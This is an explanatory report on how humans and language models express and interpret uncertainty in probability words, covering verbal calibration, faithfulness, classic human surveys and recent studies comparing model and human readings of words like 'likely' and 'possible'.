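# How humans and AI systems communicate uncertainty in words, and why verbal calibration matters

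## What it takes for an uncertainty word to be understood

People rarely give their certainty as a number. They say that rain is likely or that a treatment will probably work, and listeners infer rough odds from the word. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the same words because they learned to write from human text. A person or model has good *verbal calibration* when the claims they mark with such a word turn out to be true about as often as listeners expect.

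Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a patient's dizziness is a side effect of the blood-pressure drug he started last week, and the model replies that this is unlikely. An engineer with access to the model's internals would estimate that it gives the drug about a 5% chance of being the cause, but the doctor takes "unlikely" to mean 25%. She therefore stops the drug for a week to see whether the dizziness goes away, whereas at 5% she would have left the prescription alone and looked for another explanation. Nobody has got a medical fact wrong. Which number would serve the patient better depends on how often the drug turns out to be the cause when this model writes "unlikely", and the doctor can't see that in the reply.

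### Probability words and hedges

A *probability word* is a word or phrase for how probable something is, such as "likely", "possible" or "almost certain". Sherman Kent earlier called these "words of estimative probability" in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the wording of US intelligence reports. He wanted "unlikely" to mean about a 25% chance. Ideally, he thought, the writer would find a phrase that accurately describes how certain he is, and "exactly this message should get through to the reader". After almost fourteen years of trying, he thought the difficulties for both writer and reader were close to insurmountable.

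Uncertainty words are hard to understand partly because they have no fixed values. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models put uncertainty into words, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) describe their meaning as imprecise and varying with the speaker and situation. This vagueness is also useful, since speakers can seldom work out an exact probability and a vague word doesn't imply that they have.

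A *hedge* is any wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "I'm not sure, but". Probability words below certainty are one kind of hedge. Linguists define hedges in many ways, and *Hedging*, an overview of their definitions, describes a distinction that came out of research on how physicians talk to each other. "His feet were sort of blue" makes the content of the claim less precise, while "I think his feet were blue" keeps the content precise but weakens the speaker's commitment to it. Only the second kind of hedge bears on how probable the claim is. Even then, the hedge may have nothing to do with doubt, because people also hedge to be polite or to protect themselves in case they turn out to be wrong. For example, a colleague who writes "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be sure that you did and only be trying to be polite.

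Probability words can also describe either how often something happens or how sure the speaker is. In a leaflet, calling liver damage "unlikely" means that few patients who take the drug suffer it, and the writer may be quite sure of the figure. The model's reply about the dizziness expresses doubt about a single claim, which is either true or false. Most of what follows concerns this kind of doubt, where one can check the claims afterwards and count how many were true.

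### Why a model's text need not report its confidence

A language model takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) stresses that the model outputs this whole distribution, not a word. The chatbot built on the model chooses a token from the distribution, either the most probable one or one drawn at random, then adds it to the text and runs the model again.

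*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) defines these *token probabilities* as estimates of how likely each token is to follow the input, which is different from how likely a claim is to be true. A model asked when Barack Obama was born might begin with "1961", "August" or "He", and all of these openings can lead to the same claim. A low probability for "1961" as the first token may only mean that the probability is split among several wordings.

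Researchers therefore have to estimate *internal confidence*, which is how sure a model is of an answer. For multiple-choice questions, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the token probabilities of the answer letters. If "A" has 80% of the total across the options, the model's confidence in A is 80%. For free answers, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) repeats the question to the model 20 more times and counts how many new answers contradict the original. Four contradictions out of 20 give a confidence of 80%. The two methods may give different results, so any figure for internal confidence depends somewhat on the method.

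*Expressed confidence* is how sure the text sounds, whether in words or in numbers. It can differ from internal confidence because of how a model generates text. Suppose a model gives 55% to one birth year and spreads the rest over others. If the chatbot always picks the most probable token, it states the leading year without qualification, just as it would at 99%. It writes "probably" only if that word is itself a likely next token, which depends on how people phrase such answers in the training text and on later training that shaped the model's style. Developers can train a model to match its wording to its confidence, but next-token prediction does not guarantee a match. Asking for a number does not solve the problem either, since *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the confidence figures that models write out and the probabilities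 they assign to language as different measurements.

The reader usually cannot compare the two. Most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*), so the doctor has only the wording to go on.

Two standards apply to what the model writes. *Calibration* compares stated confidence with how often the speaker is right. When a calibrated speaker gives claims 70% confidence, about 70% of them are true. *Faithfulness* compares expressed confidence with internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes factual accuracy, which requires the output to match the outside world, from faithfulness, which requires it to match the model's internal state. For example, a model is perfectly faithful if it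 gives the same wrong birth year 20 times out of 20 and states it without a hedge.

### Three quantities and the gaps between them

Three percentages belong to any probability word that a speaker uses regularly:

- the *internal confidence* behind the word, averaged over the statements in which the speaker uses it;
- the *accuracy* behind the word, meaning the share of those statements that turn out true (for "unlikely", the share of the events so described that happen anyway);
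- the listener's *reading* of the word, the probability from 0 to 100% that the listener takes it to mean.

Saying that a model "means 80%" by "likely" is shorthand for saying that it tends to write "likely" when its internal confidence is about 80%.

Each pair of quantities can disagree. The *confidence gap* is internal confidence minus accuracy, and it is positive when the model is overconfident. The *reading gap* is the listener's reading minus internal confidence, and it is negative when the listener hears less certainty than the model has. The *verbal calibration gap* is the reading minus the accuracy, and it shows how far the word misleads the listener about the world. The gaps are tied together by simple arithmetic:

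verbal calibration gap = confidence gap + reading gap

Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for what this report calls the reading gap, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Faithfulness is also close to the reading gap, because someone has to read a text to turn its expressed confidence into a number. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability an agent would assign to it "judging purely" from the response.

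### Two invented cases

In both cases, a model writes "the diagnosis is likely X" in a hundred reports, each time with an internal confidence of 80%. A doctor reads the reports. Her rule is to start treatment at once if a diagnosis is at least 75% probable and otherwise to order another test.

| | Internal confidence | Accuracy | Reading | Confidence gap | Reading gap | Verbal calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
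| Calibrated but misheard | 80% | 80% | 65% | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| Cancelling errors | 80% | 70% | 70% | +10 | −10 | 0 |

Suppose a model writes "likely" in a hundred reports when its internal confidence is 80%, and it is right in 80 of them. A doctor who reads "likely" as 65% orders a hundred further tests, although at 80% her own rule is to treat the patient at once. An engineer who compared the model's confidence with its record would find nothing to fix, because the model is calibrated even though the doctor misunderstands it.

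With the cancelling errors, the model is overconfident. Its confidence is 80%, but it is right in only 70 of the hundred reports. This doctor hears "likely" as 70%, so she orders the tests, which is correct by her rule. She has the model's confidence wrong by ten points but is well informed about the diagnoses. Conveying the model's confidence perfectly would have led to a worse decision. If the reports had given the figure "80%" and she had taken it at face value, she would have started treatment on a hundred patients, 30 of whom did not have the disease.

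The established definitions give different results for these cases. If ordinary calibration is applied to the model's internal confidence, the misheard model passes and the overconfident one fails. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated when its text enables its reader to make calibrated forecasts, so the misheard model fails and the overconfident one passes. Both models fail on faithfulness if the doctor's reading is the measure of expressed confidence.

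Band and colleagues focus on the reader's forecast because the reader makes the decision, and a calibrated forecast lets her correctly estimate how much she stands to lose with each option. The case for faithfulness rests partly on feasibility. Yona and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to identify which of its answers are false, but it contains the information needed to report its own uncertainty, so developers have something they can work on. For the patient, the reader's forecast matters more, though that does not make a verbal calibration gap of zero sufficient.

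The zero applies only to this doctor. A colleague who hears "likely" as 80% reads the same reports and treats 30 patients for the wrong disease. Averages can hide the same problem. If half the doctors in a hospital hear 50% and the other half hear 90%, their mean reading is 70%, but none of them is well informed. The balance is also easy to upset. Suppose the developers fix the overconfidence, so that the model still writes "likely" at an internal confidence of 80% but is now right 80% of the time. The doctor still hears 70%, so she is now worse informed about how often "likely" is right and starts ordering tests she does not need.

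Even a speaker with no gap may tell the listener little. Yona and colleagues describe a system that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Similarly, a model that wrote "likely" after every claim could match its readers' expectations without helping them tell which claims are right. No single gap is therefore enough to judge whether the communication succeeded. That requires knowing all three quantities for the particular readers and kind of claim, and whether the word changes when the chance of being right changes.

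### When the listener is another AI system

All of this also applies when the listener is not human. Band and colleagues formally define the reader as a function that takes a question and a text and returns a forecast, and a language model can fill that role. Its reading of "likely" is the probability it gives when someone shows it a sentence containing the word and asks how probable the claim is.

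The case comes up in practice with *AI agents*, language models that run inside a program which lets them search, write files or take other actions over many steps. Agents often divide a job. One might search the medical literature and send the next a message, called a *handoff*, saying that an interaction between two drugs is likely. The receiving agent can act on the claim or check it first. *Reliance* is how far an agent or a person acts on a claim without checking it. An agent that interprets "likely" as more certain than the evidence supports may skip a search it needed, while one that interprets it as less certain may repeat work that was sound.

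Using the same model at both ends does not remove the problem. The receiving copy gets only the words, not the probabilities behind them, unless the system's builders pass those along separately. A model can also write "likely" when its internal confidence is 80% without answering "80%" when it reads the word, or the reverse.

An AI system that passes a message between two people can also change its uncertainty word. Ballon, in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", by which she means a chance of 1 or 2 percent. Her AI assistant turns the note into an email that tells the patient to be aware of "a meaningful risk", and the patient, who never sees the word "unlikely", begins to hesitate about the shot. In a chain of agents, such a change can happen at every handoff, and how an agent reads a message can affect how sure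 it sounds when it passes the message on.

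## How people read probability words

In March 1951 Kent and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates approved a report on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds they had in mind. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board, all of whom had agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The disagreement among the writers disturbed him more than the misunderstanding with the reader.

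### A table of words and odds

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to give probability words fixed values. They first picked 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the intelligence could support, and no reader would have noticed them. They then started from the odds instead and kept five grades between certainty and impossibility.

| Wording | Chance | Give or take |
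|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% | |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |
| Impossibility | 0% | |

The table isn't quite consistent. No term covers a chance between 12% and 20%, and Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", at 30%, although his note to readers puts it at 25%. He also saw that the lower half could mislead. A 30% chance of something dangerous is important news, but a writer who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than he means to.

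Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at his table of probability words, and others opposed it. Kent called his opponents the "poets" but admitted that they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and miss the precise meaning of a carefully chosen word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, written for the same intelligence readership, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. Decades later, Kesselman (2008) still found "a real lack of consistency" in how analysts had conveyed their assessments over 58 years.

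### Agreement on averages, disagreement between people

Kent's table sets out what writers should mean by probability words, but psychologists have mostly studied how readers interpret them, usually by showing people a phrase and asking for a number. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, did this with 188 people and 41 phrases. "Quite likely" was rated at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. Among later surveys, Fagen-Ulmschneider's had 123 respondents, while Beamen, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Ratings of Orally Presented Verbal Expressions of Probability by a Heterogeneous Sample*, interviewed 966 Australian adults about 60 expressions.

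The averages from such surveys agree fairly well. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions, whose respondents included students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions differed so little across studies that Mosteller and Youtz thought they might serve as the basis of a common code. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller got almost the same medians for 12 expressions from physicians, medical students and other medical professionals.

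*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), the most recent of these syntheses, is less reassuring. It combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018. The averages for its 35 expressions are spread evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but for 29 of the 35, the studies differed from each other by more than chance would explain. Most of the studies used students, and only one asked patients. The average for "impossible" doesn't mean that the ordinary reader takes the word to mean 7%, because nobody can answer less than 0% and so every stray answer pushes the average up.

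Individuals may interpret the same probability word differently even where averages agree. Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. If the threshold for starting treatment were 75%, some of these people would start and others would wait.

*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995), a review of the field, describes studies of army personnel, psychologists and children in which people differed far more from each other than from their own earlier answers. Each person seems to give probability words fairly stable meanings, so the disagreement between people is mostly not carelessness. People also choose different words. When 20 people described 11 probabilities in whatever terms they liked, they used 111 different phrases.

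People do agree on the order of probability words. Dhami and Wallsten found that phrases which hold the same rank in two people's vocabularies have similar meanings for them, even if the phrases themselves differ. The order holds up across languages and countries better than the numbers do. Vogel and colleagues describe a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different values. Mosteller and Youtz found that translation had only mild effects. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a foreign colleague ranks "very likely" above "likely", but much less safe to assume she puts "likely" at 75%.

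### How vague a word is for one reader

A single number can misrepresent what a word means even to one person. Budescu and Wallsten treat a word as covering a range of probabilities, some of which fit it better than others. In their experiments, a person sees two spinners, each with a sector whose size shows a probability, and judges which spinner better fits a word such as "likely" and by how much. From many such comparisons they compute a *membership function*, which gives each probability a value from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (the word fits perfectly).

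Suppose that for one reader "likely" fits 70% and 80% perfectly, fits 60% and 90% half as well, and fits none of the other probabilities she is shown. Weighting each probability by its fit gives her average reading:

(0.5 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 90) / 3 = 75%

Another reader, who thinks every value from 50% to 100% is equally likely, has the same average of 75% but will be much less surprised to learn that the speaker meant 55%.

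Budescu and Wallsten report an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability a word could stand for. The table shows the results beside the averages that Vogel and colleagues calculated, with 95% intervals derived from the standard errors of those averages. It also shows the range of individual answers for "likely".

| Expression | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
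| Impossible | average over studies | 7%, give or take 7 points |
| Perhaps | average over studies | 50%, give or take 7 points |
| Reasonably possible | average over studies | 62%, give or take 4 points |
| Definite | average over studies | 95%, give or take 4 points |
| Likely | answers of different people | from 50% to 95% |
| Almost certain | one typical person's own limits | about 10 points apart |
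| Possible | one typical person's own limits | more than 50 points apart |

The shape of the function also differs between people. For about two thirds of the people in one study, "unlikely" fitted one probability best and fitted higher or lower ones less well. For a quarter, it fitted better the closer the probability came to zero (some of these functions may peak just above zero, where the experimenters had no spinner). A vaccine doctor who writes "unlikely" for a risk of 1 or 2 percent is using the word as the second group does, and a reader in the first group may well think of a larger risk.

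In an experiment by Budescu and Wallsten, forecasters saw a spinner and described the chance in words to a listener, who bid for a gamble on it without seeing the spinner. In 23% of cases, the forecaster's phrase fitted the intended probability perfectly for the listener too. In another 27%, it fitted imperfectly but better than any other phrase the forecaster used. Budescu and Wallsten call this remarkable, given how many phrases the forecasters had to choose from. In the remaining cases, about half, another of the forecaster's phrases would have suited the listener at least as well.

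The listeners' average bids were the same whether they heard words or numbers, but their bids were less consistent when they heard words. The variance was 2.44 times as large.

Listeners also generally assigned a phrase a value closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. Other experiments found the same shift when people judged phrases that someone else had chosen. They also allowed a wider range of values for those phrases. The doctor who interprets the model's 80% confidence as 65% is making the same mistake.

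### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation in the meanings of probability words, except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Kent's essay helps explain why. He wanted to reserve the word for things that are neither certain nor ruled out and whose odds nobody can estimate. A writer who follows this rule gives no odds, so a reader asked for a number in a survey has to supply one herself, and she might say 50% because she has nothing better to go on.

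Kent admitted that people also use "possible" in ordinary speech to mean a low probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%, and rank it below "probable". The government's photo-interpreters used "possible" where Kent would have used "probable", for an identification that was reasonable and more likely than the alternatives they had considered.

If half the readers take "possible" to mean 50% and half take it to mean 20%, the average of 35% matches no reader's interpretation. Adjectives make matters worse, since "serious" in "serious possibility" raises an estimate that already differs between readers. Kent's solution was to forbid modifiers.

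### How the sentence changes the number

Seeing a probability word in context can make readers disagree more about what it means. In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom asked political forecasters to translate 14 terms into numbers, first in isolation and then within paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. According to Budescu and Wallsten, the forecasters disagreed more about most of the terms when they read them in the paragraphs. Beyth-Marom suggested that this was partly because the paragraphs contained other vague expressions, such as "hostile activities", which each reader had to interpret. She also suggested that readers may have reported how probable they themselves thought the event was, or let its importance influence their answers.

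The best-documented influence is the *base rate*, which is how common the event is in general. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten describe, weather forecasters read the word "chance" in two medical sentences. On average, they took it to mean 39% when it referred to the chance that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it referred to the chance of life-threatening effects from a flu shot. In their own work they used the word under a fixed rule, since the US National Weather Service allowed "chance" of rain only for 30%, 40% or 50%. Learning a definition in one field evidently doesn't ensure that people apply it in another, but printing the intended range next to the word does bring readers closer to it, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities*.

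In a larger experiment, an event's base rate shifted the values people gave to nine probability terms by an average of more than 11 points. For example, people gave "probable" a higher value for snow in the North Carolina mountains in December than in October. The effect was stronger for words such as "likely" and "possible" than for words such as "improbable".

Listeners are often sensible to take the base rate into account. Someone who knows that a side effect is very rare has grounds to doubt anyone who makes it sound common. But the speaker may have already accounted for the base rate. If a doctor says that a rare complication is "likely" in this patient, she has presumably considered how rare it is. A patient who then takes "likely" to mean a lower probability because the complication is rare counts the same fact twice.

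The evidence on *severity* is less clear. In three experiments with medical scenarios, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found that people on average read a phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were worse. Another study found lower values for severe outcomes, and in a third, cancer patients read probability phrases in much the same way whether the side effect of a blood transfusion was death or illness. The findings probably conflict because serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, as Budescu and Wallsten point out. When a study compares a mild diagnosis with a grave one, the grave one's rarity lowers the reading while its severity may raise it. The flu-shot sentence also mixes the two factors, although its lower reading suggests that rarity had the larger effect.

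Politeness may also lead people to read a probability word as meaning a higher probability when the outcome is bad. Patients know that people soften bad news, so a patient who hears "possibly" before the name of a grave disease may take the word as tact and conclude that the doctor is nearly sure. If the doctor was in fact unsure, the patient has overestimated the probability the doctor meant to convey. The patient has less reason to suspect tact when "possibly" comes before the name of a minor complaint.

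The number of possible outcomes also affects how people read probability words. In experiments with two possible outcomes, "even chance" fitted 50% best, but with four outcomes it fitted 25% best. Readers apparently judge whether a chance is high or low by comparing it with an equal share among the alternatives. A 25% chance of winning may therefore be a "good chance" for a horse in a field of ten, where an equal share is 10%, but it would be strange to call a 25% chance of heads "good".

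### Direction and negation

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead to different decisions. A patient might take both "there is a small chance that the drug will help" and "it is doubtful that the drug will help" to mean 20%, yet try the drug after hearing the first and decline it after hearing the second. The first phrase leads him to think of reasons the drug could work, and the second leads him to think of reasons it might not. Budescu and Wallsten credit Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun with showing that phrases have this *directionality*. A bare number doesn't capture it, which is a reason to be wary of judging a phrase only by the percentage people assign to it.

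Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, used three methods of matching words to numbers and found that positive expressions lie closer to 50% than the corresponding negatives, except for phrases with the word "chance". Lichtenstein and Newman's figures fit this pattern, with "quite likely" 29 points above 50% and "quite unlikely" 39 points below it.

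Mosteller and Youtz offer a rule of thumb for how "very" and negations such as "un-" change a probability word. Both halve the word's distance from the end of the scale, and a negation also moves it to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points below 100%, so "very likely" should be 15 points below, at 85%, and "unlikely" should be at 15%. The rule fits the older data well. "Quite likely" is at 79%, or 21 points below 100%, so the rule puts "quite unlikely" at 10.5%, and Lichtenstein and Newman found 11%.

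Because of this asymmetry, an editor who rewords a sentence only for style can unintentionally change the probability it conveys. On these figures, "the pump is quite unlikely to fail" implies an 89% chance that the pump will work, whereas "the pump is quite likely to work" implies 79%. The change almost doubles the implied risk of failure, from 11% to 21%.

### How people combine several words

Reports often contain more than one expression of doubt, sometimes within a single clause. Kent worried about sentences such as "we believe it likely that…", because his list of synonyms put both "we believe" and "likely" at 75%. Taken literally, the two would multiply to 56%, which he thought ridiculous. He argued that writers add "we believe" out of modesty and that "likely" should convey the odds by itself. This was advice on usage, and he didn't test how readers interpret such sentences.

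When a reader combines a probability word with her own knowledge of the event, the result looks more like an average of the two. In the base-rate experiments that Budescu and Wallsten review, the group's average reading fell between the word's meaning in isolation and the perceived base rate. But a later study that analysed each person separately found that relatively few people used the base rate at all for low-probability words. The group average may therefore come from mixing people who adjust for the base rate with people who don't.

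When two advisers use the same probability words, people often reach a more extreme conclusion than either adviser stated. In *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig ran eight studies with 7,334 participants, who received forecasts from more than one adviser. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) describes one of the tasks, in which two advisers predict whether a stock will rise. When both put the chance at 60% to 69%, most participants gave the same estimate. When both called a rise "rather likely", many participants thought it "quite likely" or even "very likely". The same happened with low forecasts. Estimates stayed at 30% to 39% when both advisers gave that range, but moved down towards "quite unlikely" when both said "rather unlikely".

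Mislavsky and Gaertig call this *counting*, as opposed to averaging. Participants were more likely to count when forecasts were in words than when they were in numbers, whether they saw the forecasts together or one after the other. The difference appeared for both real and invented events, and it affected participants' choices as consumers. According to Chicago Booth Review's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds*, the researchers tested several explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them. People probably didn't believe that a second verbal forecast gave them more new information than a second number. Lack of practice may play some part, since nobody learns at school how to calculate with words, as Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*.

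Whether a listener should average two forecasts or count each as further evidence depends on whether the advisers had independent evidence. Suppose an event has even odds to begin with and two advisers each arrive at 60% from separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they give odds of 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. A listener who averages the forecasts ends up too low. If both advisers read the same newspaper, the second forecast adds nothing and 60% is correct, so a listener who counts two verbal forecasts ends up too confident. The listener can't tell which case applies from whether the advisers said "likely" or "60%".

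### What to compare a model with

These results show that there is no single correct value for judging how a language model reads a probability word. If a model takes "chance" to mean 39%, it matches the average weather forecaster's reading for the twisted ankle but is 21 points higher than their average for the flu shot. A researcher who shows people the word in a medical report but shows the model the word on its own is comparing two different tasks. The same is true of a researcher who compares how people use a word as speakers with how the model interprets it as a listener, because people themselves give different values in the two roles.

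The fairest benchmark for a model's reading of a probability word is the distribution of readings that a particular group of people gives to a particular sentence. A model that always assigns 35% to "possible" might match the group's average exactly but differ from almost everyone in it. If a hospital's doctors start treatment at a probability of 75%, the hospital needs to know what share of them read "likely" as 75% or higher, which the average doesn't show.

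## How language models read probability words

Researchers have given language models the same test that psychologists give people, asking what number a probability word stands for. The result matters when a model has to interpret someone else's uncertainty, such as when summarising a doctor's notes. Researchers also use it to infer what probability the word stands for when a model writes it, but that inference is much harder to justify.

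### The first tests

Some early language models barely responded to probability words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested two of them, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on pairs of texts that differed only in the probability word. For example, both texts might describe a man in a white shirt taking a picture, but one would continue "it is certain that a man takes a picture" and the other "it is unlikely that a man takes a picture". People had already rated how probable such conclusions were. The correct word was the one whose usual human reading came closest to the rating, and the wrong word was at least 40 points off. A model passed if it gave the text with the correct word a higher score.

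GPT-2 passed on 46% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Two researchers who answered 100 of the questions got about 90% right. A second test required combining several probability words. For instance, if one event is likely and another is impossible, it can't be likely that both will happen. GPT-2 was again at chance. RoBERTa got 63% on the simpler version of this test, and the researchers got 97%.

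When Sileo and Moens trained RoBERTa on examples of each task, it reached 84% on the first test and 98% on the simpler version of the second. Training on one task helped with the other, but much less. The models could learn what the words mean, but had not learned it from ordinary text. Both models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 130 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so their failure is weak evidence about the models people use today.

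### GPT-4 and the word "likely"

Larger models return sensible numbers, so researchers can measure how far their estimates are from people's. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 17 words and phrases. They wrote short sentences with a gap, such as "They will … launch before us", put each expression in the gap and asked the model how probable the event was. They compared the answers with those in *Perception of Probability Words*, Fagen-Ulmschneider's University of Illinois online survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates, on the same 17 expressions.

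In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the survey on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance if models and people answered alike. Ballon, describing the version later published in *npj Complexity*, gives 13 of 17 and doesn't specify the model.

For eight of the expressions, the table shows the survey results and the distance between GPT-4's median answer and the human median.

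| Expression | Human median | Middle half of human answers | GPT-4's distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–98% | 0 points |
| Highly likely | 90% | 80–95% | 0 points |
| Likely | 70% | 65–75% | 15 points |
| Probable | 70% | 60–75% | 10 points |
| About even | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| We doubt | 20% | 10–30% | 10 points |
| Unlikely | 20% | 10–30% | 10 points |
| Little chance | 10% | 5–15% | 10 points |

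Tang and colleagues report the size of these gaps but not their direction. According to Ballon, GPT-4 interpreted "likely" as a higher probability than people did, which would put its median at about 85%.

In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, an article for a general audience, Kejriwal (2026) wrote that a model might use "likely" for 80% while a human reader assumes about 65%. The 15-point gap matches the preprint, but both numbers are about five points lower than the preprint's. Kejriwal offered them only as an example of what a model "might" do, but the headline presents them as a finding.

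A gap of that size can change a decision, since 70% is below the doctor's 75% threshold for treatment and 85% is above it.

### Agreement with the crowd

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 14 expressions on 94 people in the United States and ten models. Each question was about a named speaker's belief. For example, Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and the question is how probable *Maria* thinks this is. Neither the people nor the models had any information about the boss's pets, so they could base their answers only on the word. People answered in steps of five points.

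Belem and colleagues scored each answer by *proportional agreement*, the share of human answers for that expression that matched it exactly. Suppose 40% of people read "likely" as 70%, another 30% read it as 75% and the remaining 30% as 80%. A model that always answers 70% scores 40. People who answered 70% also score 40, but everyone else scores 30, so the average person scores 34. A model can therefore beat the average person by always giving the most common answer.

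Always giving the most common answer would have scored 27.6 in the real data, and individual people averaged 17.6. Gemini scored 25.4 and GPT-4 24.4, while two small models, OLMo (7B) and Gemma (2B), scored 11.1 and 8.1. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average person, and Belem and colleagues describe them as able to read uncertainty expressions "in a human-like manner". But the models' answers were much more concentrated than people's.

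Comparing average answers gives similar results. Across the 14 expressions, Gemini's mean answers were 4.1 points from the human means and GPT-4's were 4.6 points away, while an individual person's answers were typically 8.9 points away. OLMo's mean answers were 21.4 points away, not much better than the 25 points expected from random answers.

### Nineteen models and eleven words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and small ones such as Mistral-7B. They asked each model ten times for the probability it would assign to each of 11 words, presented without a surrounding sentence. They stated in the prompt that a higher number means a more probable event, because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. They compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's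 averages for people.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same probabilities for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also differed most from each other on this word. People are split over "possible", so many models may match the people who put it near 50%.

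Most other words also got higher readings from the models than from people. One can estimate by how much from the way Petridis and colleagues compare a word with its opposite:

complementarity gap = average reading of the word + average reading of its opposite − 100

If "likely" meant 80% and "unlikely" 20%, the two would add up to 100% and the gap would be zero. People's readings usually add up to less than 100%, and the models' readings fall short by less. The last column gives half the difference between the two gaps, which is how much higher the models read the two words, on average, than people do.

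| Pair | People's gap | Models' gap | Models higher by, per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −2 | −0.1 | 1.0 points |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −7 | −4.3 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable / probable | −16 | −8.8 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely / likely | −15 | −4.3 | 5.4 points |

In their abstract, Petridis and colleagues overstate one result, writing that models have a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as "unlikely" and diverge from people "at the negative end". Their full results show that models read both positive and negative words as significantly higher probabilities than people did. The upward shift was larger for negative words by an average of 2.1 points, or 0.9 points for the median model, which is borderline evidence of an asymmetry at best. The asymmetry was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers, and the researchers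 call it "suggestive rather than established" in the body of the paper.

### Why the verdicts differ

Tang and colleagues emphasize how models differ from people, while Petridis and colleagues emphasize how closely they match, but their results are fairly similar. In both studies, models agree with people on words at the ends and in the middle of the scale, but differ on many of the words in between, by a few points to about 15.

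The gap between models and people depends on which human norm is used, but neither norm consistently makes it smaller. The medians for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 90 in the University of Illinois survey, and the averages from Mosteller and Youtz add up to 85. The models' readings in the experiment by Petridis and colleagues add up to about 96, which is 6 points above the Illinois total and 11 above the Mosteller and Youtz total. For "improbable" and "probable", the models are 11 points above the Illinois total and 7 above the Mosteller and Youtz total. This comparison is rough because it mixes medians with averages, but it shows that two respectable norms can disagree by about as much as the models differ from either.

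The emphasis on statistical significance matters more, because a count of significant differences gives small and large gaps equal weight. GPT-3.5's median for "probable" was five points from the human median of 70%. That difference was significant, although 65% and 75% both lie within the middle half of the human answers, and it counts the same as GPT-4's 15-point difference on "likely". Petridis and colleagues also found significant upward shifts, but they put more weight on how closely the models' averages follow the human ones.

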